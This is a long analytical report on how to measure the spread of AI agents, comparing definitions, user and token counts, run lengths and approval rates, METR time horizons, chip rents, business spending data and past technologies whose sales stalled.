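Anthropic, in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), counted as an agent any AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* counts only systems in which the model runs its tools in a loop to achieve a goal. The consultancy McKinsey used a still stricter definition for its yearly survey, reported in *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), under which agents must be able to plan and carry out several steps of a workflow autonomously.

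OpenAI's main agent product is Codex, which began as a coding tool and now does other office work too. Around 17% of people at organisations outside OpenAI who actively used ChatGPT or Codex in mid-2026 used Codex, according to Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026). The share using agents is close to 100% if any chatbot that can use a tool counts as an agent, because ChatGPT can search the web. A stricter definition might count only people who run several agents at once, since nobody can watch them all closely. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues) found that more than 10% of Codex users ran three or more agents at once at some point each week. If that also holds at organisations outside OpenAI, about 2% of ChatGPT and Codex users there meet the stricter definition.

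| What counts as using an agent | Share of active users at outside organisations |
|---|---|
| Any chatbot that can use tools | close to 100% |
| Codex | about 17% |
| Three or more Codex agents at once | about 2% |

The first count is already at its ceiling and can't show a takeoff. The second was just above zero in August 2025, so by that definition the takeoff has happened.

In McKinsey's survey, about 20% of respondents said their organisations were scaling software coding agents, which means expanding their use beyond trials, but only 10% said they were scaling AI agents in software engineering. Some respondents apparently don't count coding agents as AI agents, so definitions can differ even within one survey.

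A supplier can also raise its user count by adding a product to the category. In July 2026 OpenAI announced 10 million weekly users of its agents, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s agents hit 10 million users as ChatGPT Work push accelerates* (2026). That total combined Codex with ChatGPT Work, a general office agent launched less than two weeks earlier. Joining it to an earlier count of Codex users would produce a jump like the one the Census Bureau caused by rewording its question.

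### Users and tokens

Johnston and colleagues report that the number of active Codex users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, with the fastest growth outside software development. Codex produced 63% of the output tokens that OpenAI's models generated for outside organisations, although only about one user in six had adopted it. These figures imply that the average Codex user generated about ten times as many tokens with Codex as the average user generated with ChatGPT. An analyst who saw only the token share would have wrongly concluded that most business users had switched to agents.

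Heavy users dominate token totals. Codex accounted for 99.8% of all output tokens generated by OpenAI's own employees, but for 85% of the average employee's, according to The Deep View's *New OpenAI data shows dramatic shift to agents*. OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* reports that the top tenth of firms by AI usage generated 2.6 times as many output tokens per active user as typical firms in January, and 8.3 times as many in June. Total tokens are the right measure for a supplier of computing power, who has to serve the heavy users, but they are a poor measure of how widely agents have spread.

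Token use can also rise without any extra work being done. OpenAI valued its researchers' median daily agent use at $2,400 in October 2026, 62% more than in September. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's caution that the rise could reflect more expensive models, or changes in how the models and the software around them behave, as well as more activity. The Next Web also pointed out that the Codex paper had no evidence on whether agents improved the quality of the work or shortened the total time.

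Chatbot figures can understate adoption. Coding help had fallen to 4.6% of ChatGPT requests by October 2026, according to *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026). With Codex growing so fast, programmers moving to it from ChatGPT is a likelier explanation than fading interest in AI for programming. The share would also fall if other kinds of request grew faster.

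In October, OpenAI reported an eightfold increase in agent use among small businesses in Europe (Webindia123's *OpenAI flags AI adoption gap in Europe* (2026)). In Italy, the number of users at small firms rose more than tenfold in five months (Engage's *AI agentica, OpenAI* (2026)). Increases this large would pass any growth threshold, but they mean little without the starting numbers, which are usually tiny for a new product.

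OpenAI released figures on agents in June, July, September, October and November 2026, but mostly for different groups of users. Outsiders can therefore rarely calculate a growth rate from two of them, which is why the S3 series was so useful.

### Unattended runs and human approval

Anthropic measured how long Claude Code works before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median run lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months. Anthropic focused more on the longest 0.1% of runs because they represent the most ambitious uses. Their length nearly doubled between October 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45.

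The length increased smoothly across model releases. If better models had been the only cause, it should have jumped with each release, so Anthropic suggests that users were also learning to trust the tool and giving it harder work. Anthropic concludes that the models could already handle more autonomy than people gave them.

Then, from mid-January, the longest runs got somewhat shorter. The number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February, and Anthropic thinks the new users may be part of the reason. If so, run lengths can fall because adoption is growing quickly. An observer would need run lengths for people who joined at the same time, so that new users don't lower the figure.

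A second measure of autonomy is how often people approve an agent's actions. By default, Claude Code used to ask users to approve each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions switched all approvals off about 20% of the time, and those with around 750 sessions did so more than 40% of the time. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of runs compared with 5% for newer users, so they had moved from checking every action to intervening when something went wrong. In a separate sample of almost a million tool calls (single uses of a tool) by agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models, 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way.

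This series now has a break. In August 2026 Anthropic announced that an automated check would replace user approval as the default on most Claude Code plans. In October it extended the change to most of its other apps, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The change must have sharply reduced the share of actions that a person approves, even among users who work the same way as before.

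OpenAI's equivalent figures cover its own staff. By mid-August 2026, its research organisation was running 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work, up from less than one before June, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). According to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work*, the heaviest 1% of users there regularly ran more than 60 hours of agent work a day, which takes at least two or three agents running around the clock.

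OpenAI presents its staff as a preview of what customers might do once cost, access and training no longer limit them. This treats the staff as a leading region, like North America in the smartphone test. But Japan had also looked like a leading region, and most firms will never have free access to the newest models or a workforce that builds them.

### Code, connectors, web traffic and accounts

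Outsiders can track some agent use without a supplier's help, much as Guy Rosen counted Amazon's server launches. Agents often sign the changes they make to public code, so anyone can track the share of changes on a code-hosting site that carry an agent's signature. This count misses private code, where most companies do their work, and agents whose users have turned the signature off. One agent can also split a job into many small changes, which raises its share without raising its output.

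Connectors are small programs that let an agent use other software, such as a calendar or a database. Their use could be an early sign of agents moving beyond programming, because a sales team's agent is of little use until it can read the customer records. Weekly use is a better signal than download counts, since automated systems may download the same connector every time they rebuild a program. OpenAI's closest measure is the share of active users who use plugins each week, which is 21% at the top tenth of firms, 9% at typical firms and 95% among its own staff.

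Agent traffic on websites mostly measures how heavily agents are used rather than how many people use them. An agent comparing hotels might open fifty pages where a person would open five. Websites can reliably recognise agents only when the agents identify themselves, and an agent working through its user's own browser looks like a person.

The number of accounts for personal agents, such as Meta's Muse, is easy to understand but measures curiosity first. Alpay and Alpay (2025), in *Reliability, Embeddedness, and Agency*, model this by adding two groups of users together:

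users = N₀e^(−αt) + U(1 − e^(−βt))

At launch, N₀ people try the product, and they leave at rate α. Meanwhile, lasting users accumulate towards a ceiling U at rate β. The total number of users falls at first if the early losses, αN₀, exceed the early gains, βU.

Suppose 10 million people try an agent in its first weeks and leave at a rate of 0.5 a month, while the number of lasting users grows towards 40 million at a rate of 0.05 a month. The total drops to 7.5 million after two months, passes 10 million again in the sixth month and eventually reaches four times its launch level. Anyone watching the total early on would wrongly infer a takeoff at launch and a collapse soon afterwards. Alpay and Alpay tested the model largely on synthetic data, so it shows what could happen but doesn't estimate how likely it is. Counting people who are still active three months after joining would avoid the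 problem.

### What firms say about agents

McKinsey's survey is one of the few sources of yearly data on agents. In the 2026 edition, which ran from 4 May to 8 June, 40% of respondents from organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue said they were scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share at smaller organisations stayed at 22%. The relative increase at large organisations is 48%, just above the 45% threshold from the smartphone and cloud tests.

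But hardly any of that growth was new adoption. The share of organisations not using agents at all fell from 30% to 27% among large organisations and from 42% to 41% among smaller ones. Large organisations were mostly moving from trials to wider use.

Trial rates in 2025 did not predict the later rise in organisations scaling agents. That year, 43% of large organisations and 37% of smaller ones were experimenting with or piloting agents. A year later, the share scaling agents had risen by 13 percentage points among large organisations and by at most one point among smaller ones. A forecast based on trial rates would have predicted similar growth in both groups.

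IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* describes an online survey of 1,719 people in 97 countries, each answering for a whole organisation. The standard error for the 595 respondents from large organisations is about two points, so chance alone can't explain a 13-point rise, though a change in who chose to answer might explain some of it. The respondents are also unusually keen on AI. Nearly nine in ten said their organisations regularly used it, compared with 25% of American firms of all sizes in the Census Bureau's November figures.

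### Capability as a leading indicator

The older goods that diffusion researchers studied often improved in quality and fell in price before takeoff. For agents, the closest equivalent to quality is the difficulty of the work they can finish. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, expresses this difficulty as a time horizon.

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR pays skilled professionals to do well-defined tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. Each model then attempts every task six times. METR fits a logistic curve that relates the chance of success to the time a person needed, and the 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. The horizon measures difficulty, and an agent usually finishes a two-hour task in much less than two hours. It is also a poor predictor of success on any single task. GPT-5 had a horizon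 of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks of roughly that length, it succeeded on every attempt at a third, failed on every attempt at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours with its earlier tasks, so it added harder ones in November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that the best public models had reached 27 hours on the new tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. In March 2025 the best horizon had been about an hour. Models did worse when success was a matter of judgement. METR asked them to design new tests for AI models, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

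The doubling time of AI time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis allowing for uncertainty in how long the human testers take. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. The increase in difficulty from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much smaller than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases in time.

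Forecasts of the horizon have also been unstable. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the end of the year. A new model was then measured at about 12 hours, with a range from 5.3 to 66, and by March she thought her forecast was much too low (Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). In November METR reported 27 hours, which is close to her original forecast, though on a different set of tasks.

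Success on real work is much lower. OpenAI estimated how often agents complete its researchers' tasks without human help, and EconoTimes reports the results:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

A rough METR-style fit to these four figures, using the midpoint of each range, gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. The October horizon is a twelfth of METR's 27 hours, and the growth is equivalent to doubling every five months. Extending the same curves to 80% success gives 13 minutes in March and 16 minutes in October, which is almost no progress.

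Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reached a similar conclusion at 80% success, finding that horizons estimated from benchmarks were 33 times those seen inside OpenAI and 41 times those seen inside Google. He extrapolated his benchmark figures from another index instead of using METR's measurements, and he used the same OpenAI data, so his result does not independently support the rough fit. OpenAI also warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they give agents. If they now assign harder work, the true improvement is larger than these figures suggest.

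Epoch AI, a research group outside the big laboratories, got similar results when it gave six models tasks from its own work. None met the standard it expects of its employees (Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). Two models that roughly tie on Epoch AI's index of benchmarks scored 17 points apart on these tasks, so benchmark scores were a poor guide even to which model would do better.

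The reliability that users need may matter more for predicting adoption than the 50% horizon. A programmer can run automatic tests on an agent's code and easily throw away the failures, so an agent that succeeds half the time is still worth using. But a wrong clause in a contract may go unnoticed for years. If most other work needs a success rate closer to 80%, the relevant horizon is only about 16 minutes and has hardly changed.

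Steady trends are also hard to use as warnings. Time horizons have grown at a steady exponential rate, so they can't show when adoption will take off unless an observer knows the level at which people start adopting. Software is the only example so far. Between August 2025 and June 2026, Codex's share of business users rose from almost zero to about 17%, while the longest time horizons grew from about two hours to 12 or more. In early 2025, nobody could have known that adoption would take off at about two hours.

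If another kind of work takes off at the same horizon as software did, but its horizon is a tenth as long as software's, it would take off 12 months after software at METR's doubling rate, or 17 months after at the slower rate estimated from OpenAI's own tasks. If the takeoff horizon is wrong by a factor of 2.3, either date would move by four to six months. A lead time of 12 to 17 months is useful to someone building a data centre, but the estimate rests on a single earlier takeoff.

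### Signs of a second takeoff

Software development has probably passed its takeoff. It accounted for nearly half of the tool calls in Anthropic's sample in early 2026, and no other field made up more than a few percent. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* gives a reason software came first. Progress sped up most in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically, so companies can train models on huge numbers of attempts.

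Agent use in other work is still at an early stage. In 2025, no more than 10% of McKinsey's respondents were scaling agents in any one business function, according to Revenue Hub, a trade site. In 2026, the highest figures were 12% in IT and 11% in knowledge management, and the lowest was 3% in manufacturing. The number of Codex users grew fastest outside software development, which may be the first sign of a second takeoff. But fast growth is easier from a small base, and some of those users may only be trying it out.

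These series could show whether agents are taking off in other work. The two percentage thresholds again apply 45% yearly growth.

| Series | Latest reading | Reading that would be a signal | What could cause a false one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller organisations scaling agents (McKinsey) | 22%, mid-2026 | 32% in 2027 | different respondents |
| Weekly plugin use at typical firms (OpenAI) | 9%, mid-2026 | 13% within a year | plugins switched on by default |
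| Software's share of tool calls (Anthropic) | nearly 50%, early 2026 | a clear fall while total calls keep rising | one new product that makes many calls |
| 80% horizon on real work (estimated from OpenAI's figures) | about 16 minutes, October 2026 | an hour or more | people giving agents easier tasks |

The horizon should move first, because people have to find agents reliable before they use them widely. If McKinsey keeps to its usual timetable, it will publish its next figures in the summer of 2027. Anthropic and OpenAI could show a change months earlier by repeating a past measurement with the same definition and the same kinds of users.

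## Compute and spending signals of AI agents

Most figures on agent use come from Anthropic and OpenAI, which choose what to publish and when. Outsiders can also look at what customers pay for tokens, what AI chips cost to rent and how much suppliers are building. Some of these figures come out weekly, and agents can affect them well before affecting user counts.

### Why agents appear in token counts first

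An agentic coding task uses about 1,200 times as many tokens as a conversation of several rounds, according to *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026). Suppose each of a firm's 1,000 employees has five such conversations a day with a chatbot, and ten of them also start giving an agent one coding task a day. The ten tasks add as many tokens as 12,000 conversations, so the firm's token use more than triples while its number of AI users stays at 1,000.

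Bai and colleagues ran eight models as agents on 500 real software problems, four times each. An agent working on one of these problems used about 3,500 times as many tokens as a model answering a single question in one step. Most of the difference is input, the text that the model reads, because an agent works in rounds and sends the model the whole history in each one. If every round adds 2,000 tokens, the model reads about 2.5 million tokens over 50 rounds and about 10 million over 100.

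A small number of agent tasks can therefore dominate total token use. *AI Agents Use 5 Times More LLM Tokens Than Humans* (Mboizi, 2026) reports that agents used about five times as many tokens as people on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. If an agent task there also used 1,200 times as many tokens as a conversation, one agent task for every 240 conversations would produce that result.

Token counts are also noisy. Some runs in the coding study used 30 times as many tokens as others on the same problem, and the extra tokens often went to rereading and re-editing the same files. Two of the models used over 1.5 million more tokens per problem than GPT-5, so a customer who switches models can change its token count without doing any more work. Some employees also had a reason to waste tokens. Fortune (2026) describes a fashion for "tokenmaxxing" in the spring, with dashboards of token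 use, before Amazon and Meta shut down their internal leaderboards in May.

Cached tokens may be a better sign of agent use than total tokens. Agents keep resending the same text, so suppliers store it and charge less to read it again. Ramp (2026), a company that sells corporate cards and expense software, treats cached tokens as a proxy for agent use. In November it reported that the cached share of Google's tokens was less than half that of its rivals.

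### Tokens, price and revenue

For a supplier that bills by the token,

revenue = tokens sold × average price per token

If revenue doubles while the price per token falls by 60%, token use must have grown fivefold (2 ÷ 0.4). Someone who saw only the revenue would miss most of the growth in use.

In the week ending 23 October 2026, businesses in Ramp (2026)'s token data spent 8.9% more on tokens than four weeks earlier and used 37.1% more of them, which implies that the average price fell by 21%. Ramp's separate price series for OpenAI and Anthropic fell by 26.8%. Other suppliers can't explain the difference, because those two companies accounted for 96% of the spending. Someone with only the spending data and the price series would have estimated token growth at 49% instead of 37.1%.

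The divergence continued in November. *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that spending rose only 8%, because the average price fell 39%. After such a fall, use has to rise 64% to keep spending level. Spending had grown 40% in October, so the spending series alone looks like the end of a takeoff. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that Ramp's broader series, which includes subscriptions, rose only 1.65% in October, so the two sources must cover very different customers.

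The average price can also fall without anyone cutting prices. Suppose ordinary input costs $1 per million tokens and cached input costs 10 cents. If the cached share rises from 50% to 80% because agents are doing more of the work, the average price falls from 55 cents to 28 cents. Customers can also lower it by moving to cheaper models. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026) put the price at $0.68 per million tokens in September, 41% below its March peak, and cited both suppliers' price cuts and employers steering staff away from the most expensive models as reasons.

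Forrester's forecast for cloud infrastructure was wrong because it misjudged how much more customers would use as prices fell, and investors in AI companies now face the same question. In the October and November figures, use grew slightly more than enough to offset the lower prices. Two months of data are too few to show what will happen if prices fall further.

### Rents and idle chips

Firms that need AI chips often rent them by the hour, so rents respond to use sooner than sales of new chips. In *The Great GPU Shortage*, the research firm SemiAnalysis (2026) tracked one-year contracts for Nvidia's H100 chip. The rent rose 38%, from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, and chips available without a contract had sold out.

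The rise in rents was an early signal. Ramp's *Business AI adoption flatlines* reported that the share of the company's customers paying for AI was flat at 45% in November 2025, after rents had started to rise. The Census Bureau's survey showed no clear acceleration until the summer of 2026. Someone watching rents would therefore have had several months' notice, although nobody could have known in October that $1.70 was the low.

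Rents rose even though supply was growing quickly. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights* (2026). If rents rise despite that growth, demand is growing even faster. Capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, against 2.6-fold for raw computing power, so counting chips or raw computing power understates growth in the agent work suppliers can handle.

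But rents partly reflect guesses about future demand. SemiAnalysis found that customers who had secured chips would not give them up even as prices rose, and some may have been holding them for demand they only expected. The news at the end of November fits that explanation. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus, and its *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* cites brokers who think some developers had committed to more than they needed.

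Other data from late 2026 showed rents rising. According to TMTPost's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%*, the rent for Nvidia's newer B200 chip without a contract was 28% higher in November than in May. Rents had risen 22% on 12-month contracts and 14% on 24-month contracts. According to DoNews' *英伟达GPU租赁价普涨，B300上涨超60%，中国算力获取承压* (2026), an automatically written summary of Nvidia's November earnings call, Nvidia reported higher rents and cloud providers at full capacity. Nvidia sells the chips, so its statements are weaker evidence than the Silicon Data price series that TMTPost used.

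Both sets of reports can be right, because chip rents may have fallen in recent weeks and still be well above their May level. Rents rose less on long contracts, which also suggests that renters expected the shortage to ease. Part of the fall may be unrelated to how much the chips are used. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, expects American export curbs to free chips that Chinese companies had been using remotely. SpaceX also cut its rent for one generation of Nvidia chips by more than a quarter.

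GPU rental prices are also comparable over time only if they come from the same index. *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that in mid-October an H100 cost $2.74 an hour in actual transactions and $3.53 in advertisements. Switching from transaction prices to advertised ones would therefore have shown a false increase of more than a quarter. Rental prices also don't distinguish demand for agents from demand for chatbots or for training new models.

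Utilisation, the share of chips running workloads, would be a better measure than rents. But outsiders mostly learn about it from remarks such as "sold out" or "full capacity", which don't show how much customers use the chips they have rented.

### Revenue, contracts and bets

Model makers' revenue reflects what customers have bought, but it understates growth in use because prices are falling. Anthropic's revenue grew nearly twelvefold in the year to the third quarter of 2026. This is the strongest evidence of demand among these signals, but the figure was published only after the quarter ended and covers all products, not only agents.

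Signed contracts reflect both current and expected use. Ramp's *Are we in an AI bubble?* (2025) found that the average AI contract signed by Ramp's customers rose from about $39,000 in 2023 to $530,000 in 2025. Those firms were probably buying partly for uses they had already tried. Anthropic's contracts for computing power, worth hundreds of billions of dollars, depend much more on expected demand, because they cover capacity for customers it does not yet have.

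Anthropic's current spending on computing is easier to compare with its sales. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* (2026) puts this spending at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, close to 60% of revenue, and growing about fourfold a year. Some of it went to training new models, which customers don't use until later.

Capital spending reflects what suppliers expect. In June, Epoch AI estimated that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. A firm that spends more than it takes in must expect a lot of growth, but it could be wrong. Corporate investment in AI more than doubled worldwide in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), but the share of Ramp customers paying for AI stopped rising the same year. Investment can therefore grow for months without a rise in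 adoption.

Share prices react within seconds, but they react to much besides AI use. The PHLX index of chip shares lost a quarter of its value over October and November 2026, according to 24/7 Wall St. Reuters reported that investors were worried about financing, returns on AI spending and whether the Democrats' midterm victory would slow the building of data centres. Only the worry about returns relates to customers, and it is more about profit than use. Over roughly the same weeks, token use by Ramp's customers rose by more than a third, so anyone who took the fall in share prices as a sign that agent use was shrinking would have been wrong.

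### What firms pay through Ramp

The Ramp AI Index covers more than 85,000 American businesses that use Ramp's cards or pay their bills through Ramp. Ramp identifies AI payments from merchant names and the lines on receipts, and counts a firm as an adopter in any month when it pays for AI. This method doesn't rely on executives knowing whether their firm uses AI, but it misses free tools and subscriptions that employees buy on personal accounts.

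Ramp's customers are also far keener on technology than most firms, according to SemiAnalysis. In October 2026, 56.8% of them paid for AI, while 25% of firms in the Census Bureau's survey said they used it. The index can still show changes in adoption as long as this bias stays constant. In the year to September, adoption among Ramp's customers rose 28%, or 12.1 points, well below the 45% threshold from the smartphone and cloud tests. According to Ramp Economics Lab's *What drives AI adoption?* (2026), it had grown 44% in the year to March, from 35% to 50.4%, which is just below the threshold.

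The index has had a break like the one in the Census survey. Ramp first reported that 32.3% of businesses paid OpenAI in April 2026. Ramp changed its method a few months later, and its *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* then reported OpenAI's share as 39.5% and described it as flat.

Late payments are a bigger danger to anyone using the newest figures. In September, Ramp reported that monthly AI spending per employee at its top 1% of firms had fallen 9.7% in August, to $7,205. It warned that this figure might change, since it had just raised July's by about 8% as more transactions came in. The index now puts August at $8,568, which is 19% higher than first reported and above the July figure used in the original comparison. Both revisions were upward, as expected when some bills arrive late. A model fitted to first releases would keep signalling slowdowns in the latest month unless it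 corrected for this.

Kharazian reports that 1% of businesses account for 80% of spending on OpenAI and Anthropic. In October the top 1% spent a median of about $10,200 per employee, compared with $16.32 at the median firm paying for AI, which would barely cover a chatbot subscription. Total spending therefore reflects a few hundred firms in technology and finance, while adoption measures how many firms have bought at least a subscription. Neither directly measures whether ordinary firms have started to use agents.

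In November, Ramp began to publish AI spending by department. Engineering teams still accounted for 72% of the spending it could classify in October, but customer service's share had grown from 0.8% in June to 13.3%, perhaps because firms were putting models into customer service chatbots. This could be the start of a second takeoff outside software. But because spending is so concentrated, a few large firms could have produced most of the increase. The number of firms whose customer service teams spend on AI would therefore be a better test than those teams' share of spending.

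Ramp has also looked for signs of agents in how token use varies over the week. Stevens (2026), in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, reasoned that agents working around the clock would spread token use across all seven days. An even spread would put 14% of the week's tokens on Sunday. Sunday's share was 9.8% at the end of 2025 and fell to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, close to its 6.5% share of card payments. Stevens concluded that employees still start and supervise most AI work.

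That result is good evidence against software that runs with nobody involved, but much weaker evidence against agents that a person starts, which can do many steps of work during working hours. Unsupervised agents could also follow the working week, because an agent that answers business customers has little to do on a Sunday when those customers are closed. The Sunday share would also fall as ordinary firms join the enthusiasts who work at weekends, even if each firm used its agents as before.

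### A forecast of the Ramp index

Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, asked its users to predict the index for April 2026 in *What will be the overall artificial intelligence (AI) model adoption rate*. The question's rules specified the figure Ramp first reported, which avoided disputes over revisions.

| Adoption in April 2026 | Crowd's probability |
|---|---|
| below 40% | 12% |
| 40–45% | 11% |
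| 45–50% | 31% |
| 50–55% | 25% |
| 55–60% | 13% |
| 60% or more | 8% |

These are the odds at one point while the question was open. Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* (2026) reported an outcome of 50.6%, so the correct range was the crowd's second choice. If each probability is spread evenly over its range, the crowd's median was about 49%, less than two points too low. Anyone who assumed November's stall would last would have been more than five points too low. The crowd probably gave these odds before Ramp published its March figure of 50.4%, because that figure would have made the answer fairly easy to predict.

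The crowd did much worse at predicting which supplier would lead. In Good Judgment Open's *What will be the difference in the artificial intelligence (AI) model adoption*, it gave about a 10% chance that more businesses would pay Anthropic than OpenAI. Its median forecast put OpenAI about 17 points ahead, but Anthropic finished 2 points ahead. Smartphone forecasters made the same kind of mistake about platforms. Misjudging the leader hardly matters to a chip maker that supplies both companies, but it could matter a great deal to a data-centre owner whose main tenant is one of them.

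### Small firms that bank with Chase

JPMorganChase's *Understanding the use of AI among small businesses* (2026) uses a much larger and more typical sample than Ramp's, covering 4.6 million small firms that had business accounts with the bank between 2019 and 2025. It counts payments to more than 500 AI services, so, like Ramp's index, it misses free tools. It also leaves out AI built into other software.

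| Year | Share of firms paying for generative AI | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 0.6% | |
| 2023 | 3.8% | 515% |
| 2024 | 6.3% | 67% |
| 2025 | 12.0% | 92% |

Growth passed the 45% threshold every year and sped up in 2025. The study's main finding is that firms that started in 2025 reached 10% adoption in six months, compared with 77 months for those that started in 2019. JPMorganChase describes this as almost 13 times faster.

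Most of that difference arises because the older firms were founded before ChatGPT was available. If we count from January of each group's first year, the 2019 firms reached 10% in about June 2025, the 2025 firms in about July 2025, and the five groups in between did so between December 2024 and April 2025. AI adoption therefore took off among firms of every age within about eight months, which a change in the kind of firm being founded would not easily explain.

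The study has three limits as a signal of agents. It permanently counts a firm as an adopter after one payment, so its adoption curves can't fall. Firms that first paid in 2024 spent a median of about $20 a month, which suggests a chatbot subscription. JPMorganChase published the 2025 figures in April 2026, when Ramp had already reported its March figures. But the study's ratio of consistent to sporadic payers could help distinguish lasting use from curiosity. It fell to 1.2 in 2023, when many firms were trying AI out, and rose to about 1.7 in 2025.

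### Ranking the signals

The signals below are ranked by how closely they track agent use, how quickly they arrive, and how independent they are of the companies that sell AI. Closeness matters most, because a fast signal is little help if it measures something else.

| Signal | Speed | Independence from sellers | Closeness to agent use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens on customers' bills, with the cached share | weekly | high | high, though waste counts too |
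| Spending by department | monthly | high | fairly high outside engineering |
| Chip rents in actual transactions | weekly | fairly high | medium, includes training |
| Model makers' revenue | quarterly | low, but in official filings | medium, hidden by price cuts |
| Share of firms paying for AI (Ramp) | monthly | high | low, includes chatbots |
| Share of small firms paying for AI (Chase) | months late | high | low, includes chatbots |
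| Signed computing contracts | irregular | low | low, mostly expectation |
| Capital spending | quarterly | low | low, mostly expectation |
| Share prices | immediate | fairly high | very low |

Ramp's figures are independent of the model makers, but Ramp sells a tool for controlling token spending, so it gains when customers worry about the cost of AI. Its token data also cover only customers who use that tool. The first row of the table would be much more reliable if a second payments company published the same weekly series, because a few large customers of one company would be unlikely to cause an increase in both.

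## False alarms and how to combine signals

A fast rise in use doesn't always last. Sales of 3D televisions and tablets grew quickly and then stalled, and virtual-reality headsets never regained their pandemic peak. In the late 1990s, telecoms companies laid far too much optical fibre because they believed a wrong figure for the growth of internet traffic. We can't use these cases to estimate how common false alarms are, because people remember them for going wrong. But each went wrong in a different way, and the adoption of AI agents could go wrong in any of these ways.

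### Three technologies that stalled

| Year | 3D televisions shipped (millions) | Growth | Tablets shipped (millions) | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 2.3 | | | |
| 2011 | 24.1 | 968% | | |
| 2012 | 41.5 | 72% | 144 | |
| 2013 | 45.0 | 8% | 220 | 53% |
| 2014 | | | 230 | 4% |
| 2015 | | | 207 | −10% |
| 2016 | | | 175 | −16% |

The television figures come from DisplaySearch, a research firm, as reported in Advanced Television's *Global 3D TV sales up 72%* (2013) and Sports Video Group's *3D TV Sales Up 8.3% in 2013* (2014). The tablet figures come from IDC. Its *Worldwide Tablet Shipments Experience First Year Over Year Decline* (2015) gives the totals for 2013 and 2014, and its *Tablet Market Shipments Hit 174.8 Million Units for FY 2016; Down 15.6%* (2017) gives the total for 2016. The other two totals follow from IDC's growth rates.

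The 45% threshold from the smartphone and cloud tests would have flagged 3D television two years in a row, when DisplaySearch was also forecasting strong growth. In January 2011 it expected 91 million sets to ship in 2014, according to Digital TV News' *3D TV Forecast to Reach 3.2 Million Global Shipments in 2010* (2011). In October 2012 it expected about 180 million to ship in 2019, according to Satellite Markets and Research's *TV to Drive Global Demand for 3D-Ready Devices* (2012). Growth collapsed in 2013. The share of television sales revenue from 3D sets fell from 23% in 2012 to 8% in 2016, according to *Shambling corpse of 3D TV finally falls down dead*, and LG and Sony left the feature out of their 2017 models.

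3D was one feature of televisions that people were going to buy anyway. LG said buyers did not rank it among their main considerations and few seemed to use it. Shipments therefore counted sets that could show 3D, whether or not anyone watched it. AI agents could spread the same way if software firms add them to products that customers already pay for.

A signal that tablets were taking off would have been right about adoption but wrong about how long sales would keep growing. Owners kept their tablets longer than IDC had expected and replaced them about as often as PCs (MacPrices' *Worldwide Tablet Growth Expected to Slow to 7.2% in 2014*), so the number of people using a tablet may have kept rising while shipments fell. Even in March 2015, IDC forecast 269 million shipments for 2019, according to Display Daily (2015). Shipments in 2023 were 128.5 million, the lowest since 2011 (IDC's *Worldwide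 Tablet Shipments Hit Their Lowest Level Since 2011 in 2023* (2024)).

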